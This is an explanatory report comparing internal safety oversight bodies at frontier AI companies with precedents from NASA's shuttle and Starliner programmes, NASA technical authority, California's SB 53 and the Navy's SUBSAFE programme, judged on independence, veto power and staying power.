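# Safety oversight bodies inside frontier AI companies, compared with NASA, Boeing and other precedents

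## Drift and three tests for oversight bodies

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them have set up oversight bodies, meaning a person, committee, board or channel meant to check the safety decisions of the people who run a project. The worry behind them is that a company competing on speed has a reason to shorten a test or relax a limit when it gets in the way, and that repeated exceptions can take the company far from its original standard without anyone deciding to abandon it. NASA, the US Navy and Boeing faced the same problem with spacecraft, submarines and airliners. Organisations like these have tried remedies since the 1960s, and investigators have documented many of the results.

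### How a standard drifts

Drift is the gradual loosening of a safety standard through many small exceptions, each of which looks reasonable at the time. It usually begins when a piece of equipment behaves in a way its designers did not expect, but nothing bad follows. The engineers study the anomaly, find a reason to tolerate it, and write down a limit on how much of it they will accept. They then judge the next anomaly against that limit instead of the original expectation.

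The standard example of drift is the Space Shuttle's booster rockets. Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints of each booster against hot gas. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, found that neither NASA nor its contractor Morton Thiokol had expected the gas to touch the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, the gas burned 0.053 inches into one ring, and the shuttle returned safely. Thiokol later calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by 0.090 inches at most, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches gone. The flights continued on that margin of about five per cent. In April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and never sealed. The backup ring held, but the gas had begun to erode it too.

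Lawrence Mulloy, the NASA manager in charge of the boosters, responded by imposing a "launch constraint", a formal status for problems serious enough to justify staying on the ground. He then waived it for every later flight, giving formal permission to fly although the safety requirement had not been met. On 28 January 1986 *Challenger* took off with its booster joints at about 31 degrees Fahrenheit. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53 degrees. A joint failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. Mulloy later agreed with a member of the commission that the criteria for flight had gone up as the erosion went up.

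The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent most of a decade studying the records of these decisions. She used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way an organisation comes to treat repeated departures from its own standard as normal. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes five steps that recurred launch after launch. Engineers saw a signal of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk, and then the launch went ahead. The first acceptance set a numerical standard, and a successful mission made that standard a precedent.

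She had expected to find misconduct. Thirteen months into her research, she checked the three most controversial "rule violations" and found that all three complied with NASA's rules. A waiver, for instance, was a signed document that closed an extra review. The engineers who argued against the launch the night before had themselves written the risk assessments that accepted the earlier damage.

The commission had given a harsher account, in which managers under schedule pressure overrode worried engineers. The limit moved in both accounts, but they differ over what the people moving it understood. Vaughan has the better evidence for the early years, since she rebuilt the whole sequence of decisions, while the commission had three months and worked backwards from the disaster. Her account fits less well with the summer of 1985, when the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to a vice-president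 of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. Boisjoly also disliked her account, and told her she made the engineers "sound like puppets". The dispute matters because the two accounts call for different remedies. If managers gambled knowingly, the agency can replace them. If competent people moved the limit while following the rules, their successors will probably do the same, and the check has to come from somebody who does not share their baseline.

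### What could drift at an AI company

AI companies have few quantities as easy to measure as the depth of a burn, but they make comparable decisions about which abilities make a model count as dangerous (capability thresholds), how long testers get with it before release, which safeguards it needs, and how freely staff may use an unreleased model inside the company. For example, a developer might give testers six weeks, then cut this to four for a model only slightly different from the last one. If nothing goes wrong, four weeks could become the standard testing period, even for a much stronger model.

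Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the conditions for drift are already in place: pressure to ship, false assurance from earlier successes, an organisational structure that keeps warnings from the people who decide, and oversight that loses its independence. They argue that each generation of models released without a catastrophe widens what the company will accept from the next. They concede that their evidence is not conclusive. A company may rewrite a threshold because it has learned that the old one was badly drawn, and outsiders would find that hard to distinguish from drift. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether revisions follow new safety findings, which would indicate learning, or competitors' moves, which would indicate drift.

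Such revisions would appear in a company's safety framework, its published policy stating which model capabilities call for which safeguards, and who decides. Frameworks began as voluntary, but the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, made them compulsory for the largest developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first US state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. The law's duties began on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

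The framework duty falls on companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework has to describe, among other things:

- how the company sets and assesses capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds;
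- what safeguards follow from those assessments;
- how it reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- how it uses outside assessors, and what internal governance makes sure that any of this happens.

A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. For the smallest company covered, that is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

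The act penalizes developers for breaking a framework but not for weakening one, which leaves room for drift. A developer that finds a limit inconvenient can change it, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. This is uncomfortably close to the NASA waiver, where an exception follows the proper procedure and becomes the rule. Still, the act creates a dated public record of reasons, which the test proposed by Barkett and colleagues requires. Earlier proposals would also have mandated third-party audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Apart from its provisions for whistleblowers, the act leaves the design of internal oversight to the company. It does not require a safety committee or set rules for the membership or powers of one.

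### Three tests

Because companies design their own oversight bodies, readers need a way to tell a strong body from a weak one. Three tests capture most of the difference, and readers can usually apply them using charters, bylaws, contracts and the historical record.

The first test is independence. A body is independent to the extent that its members, money, staff and information come from someone other than the people it checks. The relevant questions are who appoints the members and can remove them, who pays them, whom their staff work for, and who tells them what is going on. The last question is the easiest to forget. Before *Challenger*, NASA had outside safety regulators who were independent on paper, but they inspected at long intervals, and Vaughan found that a problem reached them only if NASA's own engineers had already defined it as serious. NASA's internal reviews similarly lost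 detail on the way up. Day-long arguments over thick packages of charts at the lowest tier were cut to two pages and ten minutes at the top.

The second test, veto power, measures what the body can stop. Veto power has four grades, and a good way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the body does nothing.

| Grade | What the body can do | If the body stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Consent right | Its approval is necessary before the project can proceed or waive a requirement | The project waits |
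| Delay power | It can hold up a decision until the project meets its conditions | The project proceeds |
| Appeal right | It can take a disagreement to a higher authority, which decides | The project proceeds |
| Advisory role | It can recommend | The project proceeds |

The step from consent right to delay power is larger than it looks because it shifts the burden of proof. The project has to make its case under a consent right, while under the other three grades somebody has to object in time and with enough evidence. A body that is short of staff or unsure of its position will tend not to object. Barkett and colleagues describe the burden of proof shifting the same way in the years before *Challenger*, until those who urged caution had to prove a launch unsafe.

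A veto also does little when the wrong person holds it. The launch constraint on the boosters was strong, but the same project manager imposed and waived it, and the two levels of management above him apparently did not know it existed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the conference call on the night before the launch, when Thiokol's engineers raised their objections.

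The third test is staying power, meaning whether the body keeps its powers, staff and budget for years. The documents show who can amend its charter or abolish it, and whether that requires the body's own agreement. The historical record shows how long its powers lasted in practice, which is often not long, because the memory of an accident fades faster than the pressure that led to it. Vaughan ended her 1996 book on *Challenger* by observing that NASA was again short of money and that few of the leaders who had lived through the disaster were still there. She predicted another accident, and in 2003 NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia*.

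### Why a second reviewer may add little

It is tempting to think that two checks must be about twice as good as one, or better. Some invented numbers show why that depends on independence. Suppose two reviewers each miss a given flaw 60 per cent of the time when they are under schedule pressure and 10 per cent of the time otherwise, and that pressure is present in 30 per cent of cases. Each reviewer alone then misses 25 per cent of flaws:

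0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25

If their errors were unrelated, both would miss the same flaw 0.25 × 0.25 of the time, or 6.25 per cent. But if they work for the same organisation and the same deadline presses on both, the sum has to treat the pressured and the calm cases separately:

0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.115

11.5 per cent of flaws get past both reviewers, nearly double what a manager would calculate by multiplying their error rates. About 94 per cent of these misses occur in the pressured cases, where the second reviewer was supposed to help.

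With the same numbers, adding a third reviewer under the same deadline lowers the combined miss rate from 11.5 per cent to about 6.6 per cent. Keeping two reviewers but shielding one from the deadline, so that this reviewer misses 10 per cent in every case, lowers it to 2.5 per cent. Even the 11.5 per cent rate holds only if the reviewers examine the evidence separately. If the second sees only what the first passes on, the pair could miss the full 25 per cent.

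Researchers who study dangerous technologies disagree about how much safer extra checks can make an organisation. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) drew on the two leading schools of thought.

High reliability theory is more optimistic. It holds that a well-designed and well-managed organisation can compensate for human shortcomings and so avoid mistakes that would end in catastrophe elsewhere. According to the theory, if each component is reliable, including the people and the checks, the whole will be reliable. The board thought this theory described the culture NASA ought to have well, and feared that managers who believe accidents are inevitable will accept risks they could have prevented.

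Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984, is more pessimistic. Perrow expected serious accidents sooner or later, whatever managers did, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can step in. Safeguards add to that complexity, and the board drew on the theory to warn against blind faith in redundant warning systems, which can interact in ways nobody planned. The two-reviewer calculation leaves out this risk. If a company adds a fourth committee to three existing ones, each may assume another has done the review.

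### What the precedents cannot prove

Most of the famous cases are known because they ended in an explosion or a crash, and looking only at failures is a poor way to learn what causes them. Managers made this mistake on the eve of the *Challenger* launch. They compared the temperatures of the flights on which O-rings had suffered damage and saw no pattern, but they had left out the flights without damage. With those included, the commission counted three incidents in twenty flights at 66 degrees or warmer, and damage on all four flights at 63 degrees or colder.

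Anyone who studies only organisations that failed is in the position of those managers. Barkett and colleagues chose their historical cases for the quality of the records, and say that the cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in disaster. They also cite a review of thirty-three studies that found normalized deviance in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare, but people who look for drift after trouble tend to find it. Successes are harder to study because an accident that a safety board prevented leaves no wreckage or commission of inquiry, and often nobody can say whether it would have happened. There is some research on organisations that mostly get things right, though much less than on failures. Vaughan (2024) counts her later book on air traffic control as her "negative case".

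Inquiries have their own bias. Fifteen working engineers were on the call the day before the launch. The commission heard from the seven who had opposed launching and from none of those in favour.

Structure is also hard to separate from culture. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed both. An organisation that gives its safety engineers a real veto probably took them seriously already, so its good record may owe less to the veto than an outsider would suppose. Copying its organisation chart might then achieve little. Vaughan's evidence supports this, since NASA's managers and engineers had the same training and largely thought alike, and a new reporting line does not by itself change that.

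Drift is probably harder to notice in AI than in rockets. Engineers could take an O-ring out and measure the burn, but an AI model's failures are more diffuse, and it is often unclear whether a strange behaviour is an anomaly at all. However, AI developers employ substantial safety teams and know this literature, which NASA could not have known in 1981. Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough while the incentives stay as they are, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

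## NASA's technical authority

NASA's main internal safeguard against drift is technical authority, which makes engineers outside a project's chain of command responsible for its technical requirements and any waivers to them. The agency adopted it after losing *Columbia* in 2003. By then NASA had run separate safety offices for more than thirty years, and technical authority is easiest to understand as a response to their failures.

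### Safety offices on the programmes' money

NASA briefly had an Office of Reliability and Quality Assurance in the early 1960s, but the human spaceflight programme paid for it, and by 1963 it had disappeared from the organisation charts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described NASA's safety effort over the next few years as a "loose federation" in which each programme's contractors and project offices assessed the risks.

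In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test of the Apollo 1 capsule. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside advisers, and told NASA to set up separate safety and reliability offices at its headquarters and at the field centres that worked on human spaceflight. But these offices got their budgets from the programmes they checked, and still did when NASA lost *Challenger* in 1986.

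The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, saw the safety staff's lack of independence as a basic defect. It recommended an Office of Safety, Reliability, and Quality Assurance, headed by an associate administrator who would report directly to NASA's Administrator. The office would have "direct authority" for safety throughout the agency, enough staff for the job, and no part in running programmes.

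NASA Administrator James Fletcher created the office in July 1986. Its head, an associate administrator, promptly began studies of in-flight anomalies, overtime and the lack of spare parts. But Fletcher left out the parts of the recommendation that would have shifted power. The associate administrator had no direct authority, and safety work across the agency still depended on programmes and centres for money. NASA also abolished the position of Chief Engineer, which had included oversight of safety.

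The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in 1990. It concluded that NASA still "did not have an independent and effective safety organization". Most of the reform had gone into the headquarters office. At the field centres, where the engineering happened, safety offices got most of their funds from the activities they oversaw. The auditors wanted NASA to fund all of these offices centrally, and reported that most of the agency's own safety managers thought this would secure the offices' independence. The change would have cost little, since it mainly meant moving existing money to a different budget line, but NASA had still not made it in 2003.

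Meanwhile, under the 1996 Space Flight Operations Contract, NASA handed most of the shuttle's day-to-day work to one contractor, United Space Alliance. The contractor took on "oversight" of production, safety and cost, while NASA kept "insight" through reviews and performance measures. The agency gave up tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections and a large part of its in-house safety expertise. Experienced engineers changed jobs, and less experienced ones took over the monitoring.

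The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reviewed the contract in November 1996 and found no unacceptable new risk. Three years later, after several close calls, NASA appointed its own team to look again. The team found that shuttle managers were using past success to justify accepting more risk, that the system for tracking waivers was deficient, and that the safety organisation was not independent enough.

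Before every shuttle flight, NASA and the operating contractor each certified that the shuttle was ready. In 2002, a task force supported by the RAND Corporation proposed that an independent safety body certify it too, so that the body would hold one of "three keys". No shuttle could have launched without all three, which would have given the safety body a consent right. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later thought the scheme imperfect but agreed that an independent body needed the power to halt a launch.

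During the space shuttle *Columbia*'s launch in January 2003, insulating foam came off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Foam had hit shuttles before, and managers had learned to tolerate it without a good engineering reason. Engineers on the Debris Assessment Team tried to assess the damage, but they had a vague charter and little direct contact with mission managers. The safety staff stayed silent. The shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven people aboard.

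NASA had assured the board's investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. At best, this was a power to delay, and although thousands of people had it, it made no difference during the flight.

### The warrant holders

The safety offices had never controlled the technical requirements. The board's recommendation R7.5-1 therefore called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority "responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them", as NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* restate it. The authority would also build a system for identifying, analysing and controlling hazards throughout the shuttle's life. Under such a rule, the manager of the shuttle's boosters could not have waived his own launch constraint before *Challenger* without the agreement of an engineer who did not work for him.

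NASA's first version of technical authority, in 2004, was the Independent Technical Authority, set out in policy directive NPD 1240.4. The directive defined technical authority as the power to establish, approve and maintain technical requirements, processes and policy. It was "independent" because the programmes had no organisational or financial control over the people who held it. The Administrator delegated the power to the Chief Engineer, a post NASA had by then restored, and the Chief Engineer delegated it to individual experts by "warrant".

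A warrant belonged to a person, not to a position. Some holders covered a system: the shuttle had three, for the orbiter, propulsion and ground operations, and the International Space Station had one. Others covered an engineering discipline across the whole agency. The rules for all of them were unusually strict:

- A warrant holder could not report to a programme or project manager.
- The money came from a general pool at headquarters. Warrant holders and the people helping them charged their hours to that pool whenever they did warrant work.
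- Within the area of the warrant, the holder set the technical requirements and decided whether to approve any departure from them.
- On questions of human safety, and only on those, the holder's authority equalled that of the programme manager. If the two disagreed, headquarters decided.

Suppose a valve in the orbiter did not meet its specification. Previously, the project's engineers could write a rationale for flying with it, and the project's manager could accept it. Under the new system, the orbiter's warrant holder would consult the warrant holder for the relevant discipline, compare the alternatives and their risks, and approve or refuse the departure from specification. If the orbiter's warrant holder did not respond, the valve would not fly. A manager who still wanted to fly it would have to take the case to headquarters.

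Each warrant holder also recruited "trusted agents" around the agency to gather and analyse data, so the holder did not have to rely on the project's own presentation. NASA also set up an Engineering and Safety Center whose experts could examine urgent problems at short notice. The older safety offices continued as a second check.

The arrangement had its own weaknesses. A warrant holder had a network rather than a department, and depended on centre managers to lend people. Each subject relied heavily on one expert's judgement. Programme managers also kept control of cost, schedule and mission content, where many safety problems start.

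### Griffin moves the authority into the engineering line

The Independent Technical Authority lasted about a year. Michael Griffin, who became Administrator in 2005, replaced it in 2006 with an arrangement called Technical Excellence and Technical Authority, dropping the word "independent". The new arrangement moved power over requirements from the warrant holders to the centres' existing engineering directorates and to a chief engineer for each project.

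In an e-mail to NASA executives in early 2006, Griffin divided the responsibility for a flight into separate certifications so that it would be obvious who was responsible for what. The technical authority would certify that the requirements were good enough for safe operation. The programme manager would certify that the programme had met them, and the safety office would certify that the manager had complied. This looks like the three keys of 2002, except that all the signatories were inside NASA and the Administrator could settle any dispute among them.

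NASA also argued that the people who knew the hardware best should hold the authority. A requirement would belong to the organisation responsible for a discipline instead of to a single expert. Stature mattered too, because a lone specialist with a warrant may have formally ranked equal to a programme manager but probably had less influence in meetings. The project chief engineers were mostly senior people with broad experience, and NASA created technical fellows, who led their disciplines across the agency and were paid on a level with executives.

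Griffin, in *The Role of Governance*, denied that NASA's arrangement gave up independence. He said that finishing on time and within budget was in permanent tension with the engineers' urge "to do things perfectly". If one chain of command handled both, he argued, one would always override the other. NASA therefore kept programme managers and engineers in separate chains that met only in the Administrator's office.

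The case against the change is that the technical authorities were too close to the projects. They now sat in the same directorates as the engineers who did the projects' work, and people in that position tend to share a project's view of what is normal. Dependence on project funding also remained a problem. According to NASA's FAQs, working-level engineers may not serve as engineering technical authorities because the programme or project pays them. But a technical authority still relies heavily on their analysis.

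The 2006 rules let a project's technical authority also serve as its systems engineering manager, a job inside the project, if the project manager agreed to the appointment. To limit the conflict of interest, NASA required the Chief Engineer to approve every dual appointment and barred anyone with both jobs from deciding on waivers of agency or centre requirements. A second engineer without a dual role had to agree to any change to requirements set at the project's own level. These safeguards were sensible, but the warrant system had not needed them because a warrant holder could not work for the project manager.

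Griffin's point about accountability is a good one, and a power is worth little if nobody important holds it. In a second e-mail, he explained that engineering managers could argue with a programme manager's trade-offs, and that the programme manager should listen. The programme would make the final decision unless the Administrator's office overruled it. But Griffin said that overruling the programme should be "a big deal", which would make an engineer hesitate to ask for it.

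The first prominent appeal came in 2006, when the shuttle programme decided to launch STS-121, the second flight after *Columbia*. Officials on the institutional side, which included engineering and safety, appealed because they feared that more foam would break off the tank, this time from the ice-frost ramps, which shielded brackets on its outside. Lower levels could not settle the matter, so it went to Griffin. He let the launch go ahead, and the shuttle returned safely.

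Griffin later cited the case as proof that the system worked, because such a large decision had reached the top of the agency. The warning did get much further than the engineers' warnings had before *Challenger*. But Griffin, who decided the appeal, was also committed to completing the Space Station and retiring the shuttle by 2010. NASA's appeal process has limited independence because the administrator who hears the appeal is responsible for the schedule as well as for safety.

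### How a waiver works under the 2006 rules

NASA has three technical authorities: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical. The Administrator delegates power to the head of each, who passes it to named individuals, usually through the centre directors. The programme or project these individuals check does not fund them. In engineering, centre engineering managers, not the project, sign their appraisals. The individuals also sit on the project's review boards, which lets them hear about problems early.

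A project needs the technical authority's consent to depart from an agency or centre requirement, but not to drop a requirement it set itself. NASA's FAQs use a pressure tank as an example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency standard demands a safety factor of 1.5 and a project chooses 1.8 because the tank technology seems risky. The project may later drop the extra 0.3, but it cannot go below 1.5 unless the technical authority for that standard agrees. If the authority refuses, the project manager can accept the refusal, withdraw the request, or ask the next level of both the project and technical authority chains to review it.

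For most project decisions, which do not involve a waiver of that kind, the technical authority can only file a Dissenting Opinion, which sends the dispute up both chains, if necessary to the Administrator. The dissenter has to believe that a decision is flawed and should change for the good of the agency, and "I would not do it that way" does not qualify. Meanwhile, the project manager may proceed "at risk" after informing the next level up, so the appeal can end after the project has already done what the dissenter wanted to prevent.

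A project can drift by gradually using up its own margins, without needing a waiver until it reaches the agency's limit. A technical authority on the board would see each step, but would have to rely on judgement to object to it.

### Starliner before the launch

Boeing's crew capsule, Starliner, was the system's hardest test since the shuttle. After retiring the shuttle in 2011, NASA decided to buy rides to the Space Station instead of owning the spacecraft. In 2014 it gave Boeing a fixed-price contract worth $4.2 billion and SpaceX one worth $2.6 billion. SpaceX's Crew Dragon carried its first astronauts in 2020. But on Starliner's first uncrewed flight, in 2019, a coding error made the capsule burn too much fuel to reach the station. On the second, in 2022, three thrusters failed, according to Aerospace America.

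On 5 June 2024 Starliner took off for the International Space Station with two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, for a visit of eight to fourteen days. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and for a time the crew could not fully control it. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. NASA sent Starliner home empty in September 2024, and the astronauts came back in a Crew Dragon the following March.

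NASA commissioned an independent investigation in February 2025 and published the findings, with redactions, a year later. The investigators drew on 66 interviews for their account of the organisation. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes the findings at length. Even before the 2019 flight, tests had shown that the thrusters might exceed their qualification limits, the highest temperatures at which engineers had shown they worked. Thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights. The investigators wrote that NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues" and so misjudged how serious the risk was.

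Jared Isaacman, who became NASA Administrator in December 2025, said that investigations of the earlier flights had often stopped before finding a cause, applied a fix, or accepted the problem as an "unexplained anomaly". This is very close to the pattern Diane Vaughan found in NASA's handling of the shuttle's O-rings. It happened with technical authority in place and with officials who knew the history of both lost shuttles.

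The technical authorities' response is harder to establish. In his letter to NASA's staff, *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026), Isaacman wrote that from the outset the agency "approved variances and agreed to fly it", but he did not name who had approved them. The best clue is in the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). NASA had waived the failure-tolerance requirement, which sets how many failures a system must survive, for the crew module's thrusters. The crew module is the part of the capsule that carries the astronauts back through the atmosphere. NASA apparently lacked the flight or qualification data to justify the waiver, and the panel could not tell how the agency had made the decision.

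The waiver mattered because one of those thrusters failed on the way home, leaving a single working thruster for one axis of control. No crew was aboard, but the investigators concluded that a crew would have died if that thruster had failed too.

Technical authority exists to control waivers. If the waived requirement was an agency requirement, the 2006 rules required a technical authority to agree to the waiver. Either someone with that authority agreed on thin evidence or NASA bypassed the authority, and I can't tell which.

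The panel did not establish which. The Space Review mentions no technical authority who refused the waiver or appealed against the launch, but this is only weak evidence that nobody did, because NASA blacked out much of the technical part of the report.

### The decision to bring the crew home on another craft

The technical authorities' role is clearer in the weeks after docking. NASA and Boeing tested thrusters on the ground and in orbit for about two months, but could not quantify the risk that more would fail during the return. In August 2024 NASA decided to leave the crew on the station. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, whose members followed the process closely and sat in on flight readiness reviews, wrote in January 2025 that the technical authority experts had "an appropriate voice". It praised NASA for requiring proof that the return was safe instead of requiring those with doubts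 to prove that it was dangerous.

Many of the people the investigators interviewed remembered the discussions differently. Some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Some thought managers from Boeing and NASA's Commercial Crew Program were lobbying when they claimed to be presenting data. One said that arguing the other side felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Others recalled yelling. Meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them in case the decision on how to bring the crew home would be made at one.

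Both accounts may be true, since the panel was judging the process as a whole and the investigators were asking people about its daily meetings. The interviews are better evidence on the burden of proof, because the people who had to raise objections know best how hard it was. Isaacman's criticism of the leadership calls for a little more caution, because he was judging his predecessors and had flown twice on the rival Crew Dragon.

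NASA made the right decision, as the thruster failure on the empty capsule's return confirmed. It is less clear how much credit technical authority deserves. The crew had a safe place to wait and another craft to come home in, and the flight had already met the test goals that needed people aboard. Saying no was therefore much easier than it would have been before the launch. The same check may not work when saying no means another year's delay rather than a longer stay in orbit.

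### Twenty-one months to call it a mishap

NASA's most serious class of accident, the "Type A mishap", covers damage and mission costs of at least $2 million, the loss of a crewed craft, or an unexpected departure from controlled flight. The class includes both the lost shuttles and a research aircraft that landed with its wheels up. The Starliner crewed test flight cost NASA roughly a hundred times the threshold, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Yet NASA did not declare a mishap during the flight, and classified it as Type A only when it released the investigation on 19 February 2026. NASA's inspector general put the delay at 21 months in *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, and blamed ambiguous reporting rules for holding up later reviews.

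A prompt declaration would have moved responsibility for the investigation to NASA's safety office, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. Without one, the programme that wanted Starliner to succeed remained central to the investigation of its problems, and for months people were unsure who owned the risk. NASA had given the anomalies on the uncrewed 2019 flight a lesser designation, "high visibility close call", but did not apply even that to the 2024 flight, which carried two people.

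The safety panel's 2025 annual report called the omission a "diffusion of safety accountability", according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. This was much harsher than the panel's verdict a year earlier. The omission also shows a limit of technical authority, since an engineer can own every requirement and waiver and still have little control over an event that nobody has officially declared.

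### What the engineers could see

The investigators named three root causes, all organisational. NASA had taken a hands-off approach early in the programme and never learned enough about the capsule to accept it with confidence. Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, so thrusters operated outside their qualified range. The Commercial Crew Program accepted more risk because it wanted a second successful provider.

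The hands-off approach did the most damage to technical authority. Although Boeing did not pay NASA's engineers, they relied on it for much of what they knew. The inspector general found that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because of its long experience, and had not used even its limited contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator training. The 2014 contract had repeated the 1996 arrangement, in which a company did the work and NASA kept "insight". Even an engineer with an unquestioned right to refuse a waiver will tend to grant it if the only detailed analysis comes from the company that wants it.

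The programme was also under heavy schedule pressure. For 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight, it was within six months of a planned launch date. Isaacman said that more than 30 launch attempts had caused "decision fatigue" (Michigan Public, 2026). Witnesses told the investigators they believed the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. The technical authorities were formally outside this pressure, but they worked every day beside people who were under it.

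### What has changed since

The safety panel's 2025 annual report, published six days after the Starliner findings, contained four principles for technical authority. *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) lists them as assured independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent application of standards across programmes, adequate resourcing, and sustained commitment from leaders. The principles cover independence and long-term support well, but none covers what a technical authority should be able to stop, which is odd after a flight that went ahead on a waiver the panel could not trace.

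On related problems, the panel formally recommended that NASA write contracts that give its engineers as much access as their responsibility for safety demands, and that it require a prompt declaration after any event that affects the safety of a crew or spacecraft. NASA said Isaacman promised in reply to rethink how it buys spacecraft and to turn some contractor jobs into civil service posts, which could help the engineers see more. He also promised "leadership accountability" for Starliner but gave no details at the time. His published response included no new power for the technical authorities and no change to how NASA pays them.

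NASA's technical authorities will also have fewer colleagues to consult. SpaceQ reports that budget cuts drove out staff in 2025 at a rate NASA had not seen in years, and that the panel expected the workforce to fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, the smallest since 1960. The panel was particularly worried about losing experienced engineers. A technical authority who cannot find anyone to check a contractor's thermal model is less able to use the veto the directive grants.

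NASA has at least been slower to fly Starliner again. Isaacman ruled out another crew until engineers understand and correct the causes of the thruster failures and fully qualify the propulsion system. In June 2026 NASA and Boeing were still working through the investigators' findings, and the next flight, without a crew, was possibly a year away, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026). Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) reported that by September the next crewed flight had slipped to 2028 because the capsule needed further safety redesigns. NASA became more cautious after a public embarrassment and an order from its leadership, so the delay is weak evidence about technical authority.

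### The two versions on the three tests

| Test | 2004 version: warrant holders | 2006 version: engineering line |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Strong. Headquarters paid, and no holder reported to a programme manager | Moderate. Separate pay and appraisal, but close ties to project engineers and some dual roles |
| Veto power | Consent right over departures from technical requirements, with disputes going to headquarters | Consent right over waivers of agency and centre requirements, and an appeal right on most other decisions |
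| Staying power | Weak. It lasted about a year | Strong so far. It has lasted since 2006, though staffing is in doubt |

The 2004 version gave engineers more independence and somewhat more veto power, but it didn't last long enough to show how it would have worked in practice. Griffin's supporters could fairly argue that warrant holders might have become isolated experts whom programme managers learned to avoid. Neither version required the engineers' approval for the launch itself.

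The 2006 version, however, has lasted longer, probably because it required managers to give up less and so gave them less reason to get rid of it. Both versions rested on NASA's own directives, so Griffin could replace the first without an act of Congress or the consent of the warrant holders, and a later Administrator could replace his in the same way.

Warrant holders probably would not have kept Starliner on the ground. They would have been freer to refuse the thruster waiver, and their trusted agents might have brought them better information from inside NASA. But Boeing held most of the missing knowledge, and its contract gave NASA's engineers limited rights to ask for it.

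## US Navy safety programmes and the Aerospace Corporation

Before advising NASA how to reorganise, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board studied three organisations that handled dangerous technology and had few accidents. Two are US Navy programmes: SUBSAFE, which protects submarines against flooding, and Naval Reactors, which is responsible for their nuclear plants. The third, the Aerospace Corporation, is a non-profit that checks rockets for the US Air Force.

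### How SUBSAFE works

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the Navy did not know the exact cause but that a pipe joint had probably failed, flooding the engine room with seawater. In this account, spray shorted the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air lines that should have emptied the ballast tanks.

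*Thresher* had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last shipyard stay, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on the understanding that this would not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent of those tested were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 may have been. The inspection was in effect only advisory, and the submarine sailed.

The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months later. It covers only keeping water out and getting the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Sullivan, who was in charge of the technical requirements, called them "non-negotiable". It is easier to keep a short list of requirements non-negotiable than a list covering everything that could go wrong at sea.

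Anyone who welds, installs or tests a part that matters for those two purposes must leave a signed record, which the Navy calls "objective quality evidence". Without it, nobody can certify the part, however good the work was. When a shipyard finishes building or overhauling a submarine, the programme manager presents the records to a certifying official. Two other people must be present and agree: one from the technical authority, which is responsible for the requirements, and one from the SUBSAFE office, which audits compliance. Either can stop the certification until a problem is resolved.

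The two offices therefore have a right of consent. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, a programme manager also needs approval from both the requirements owner and the auditors to "tailor" a requirement. The Navy grants waivers, but Sullivan said it treats them as exceptions.

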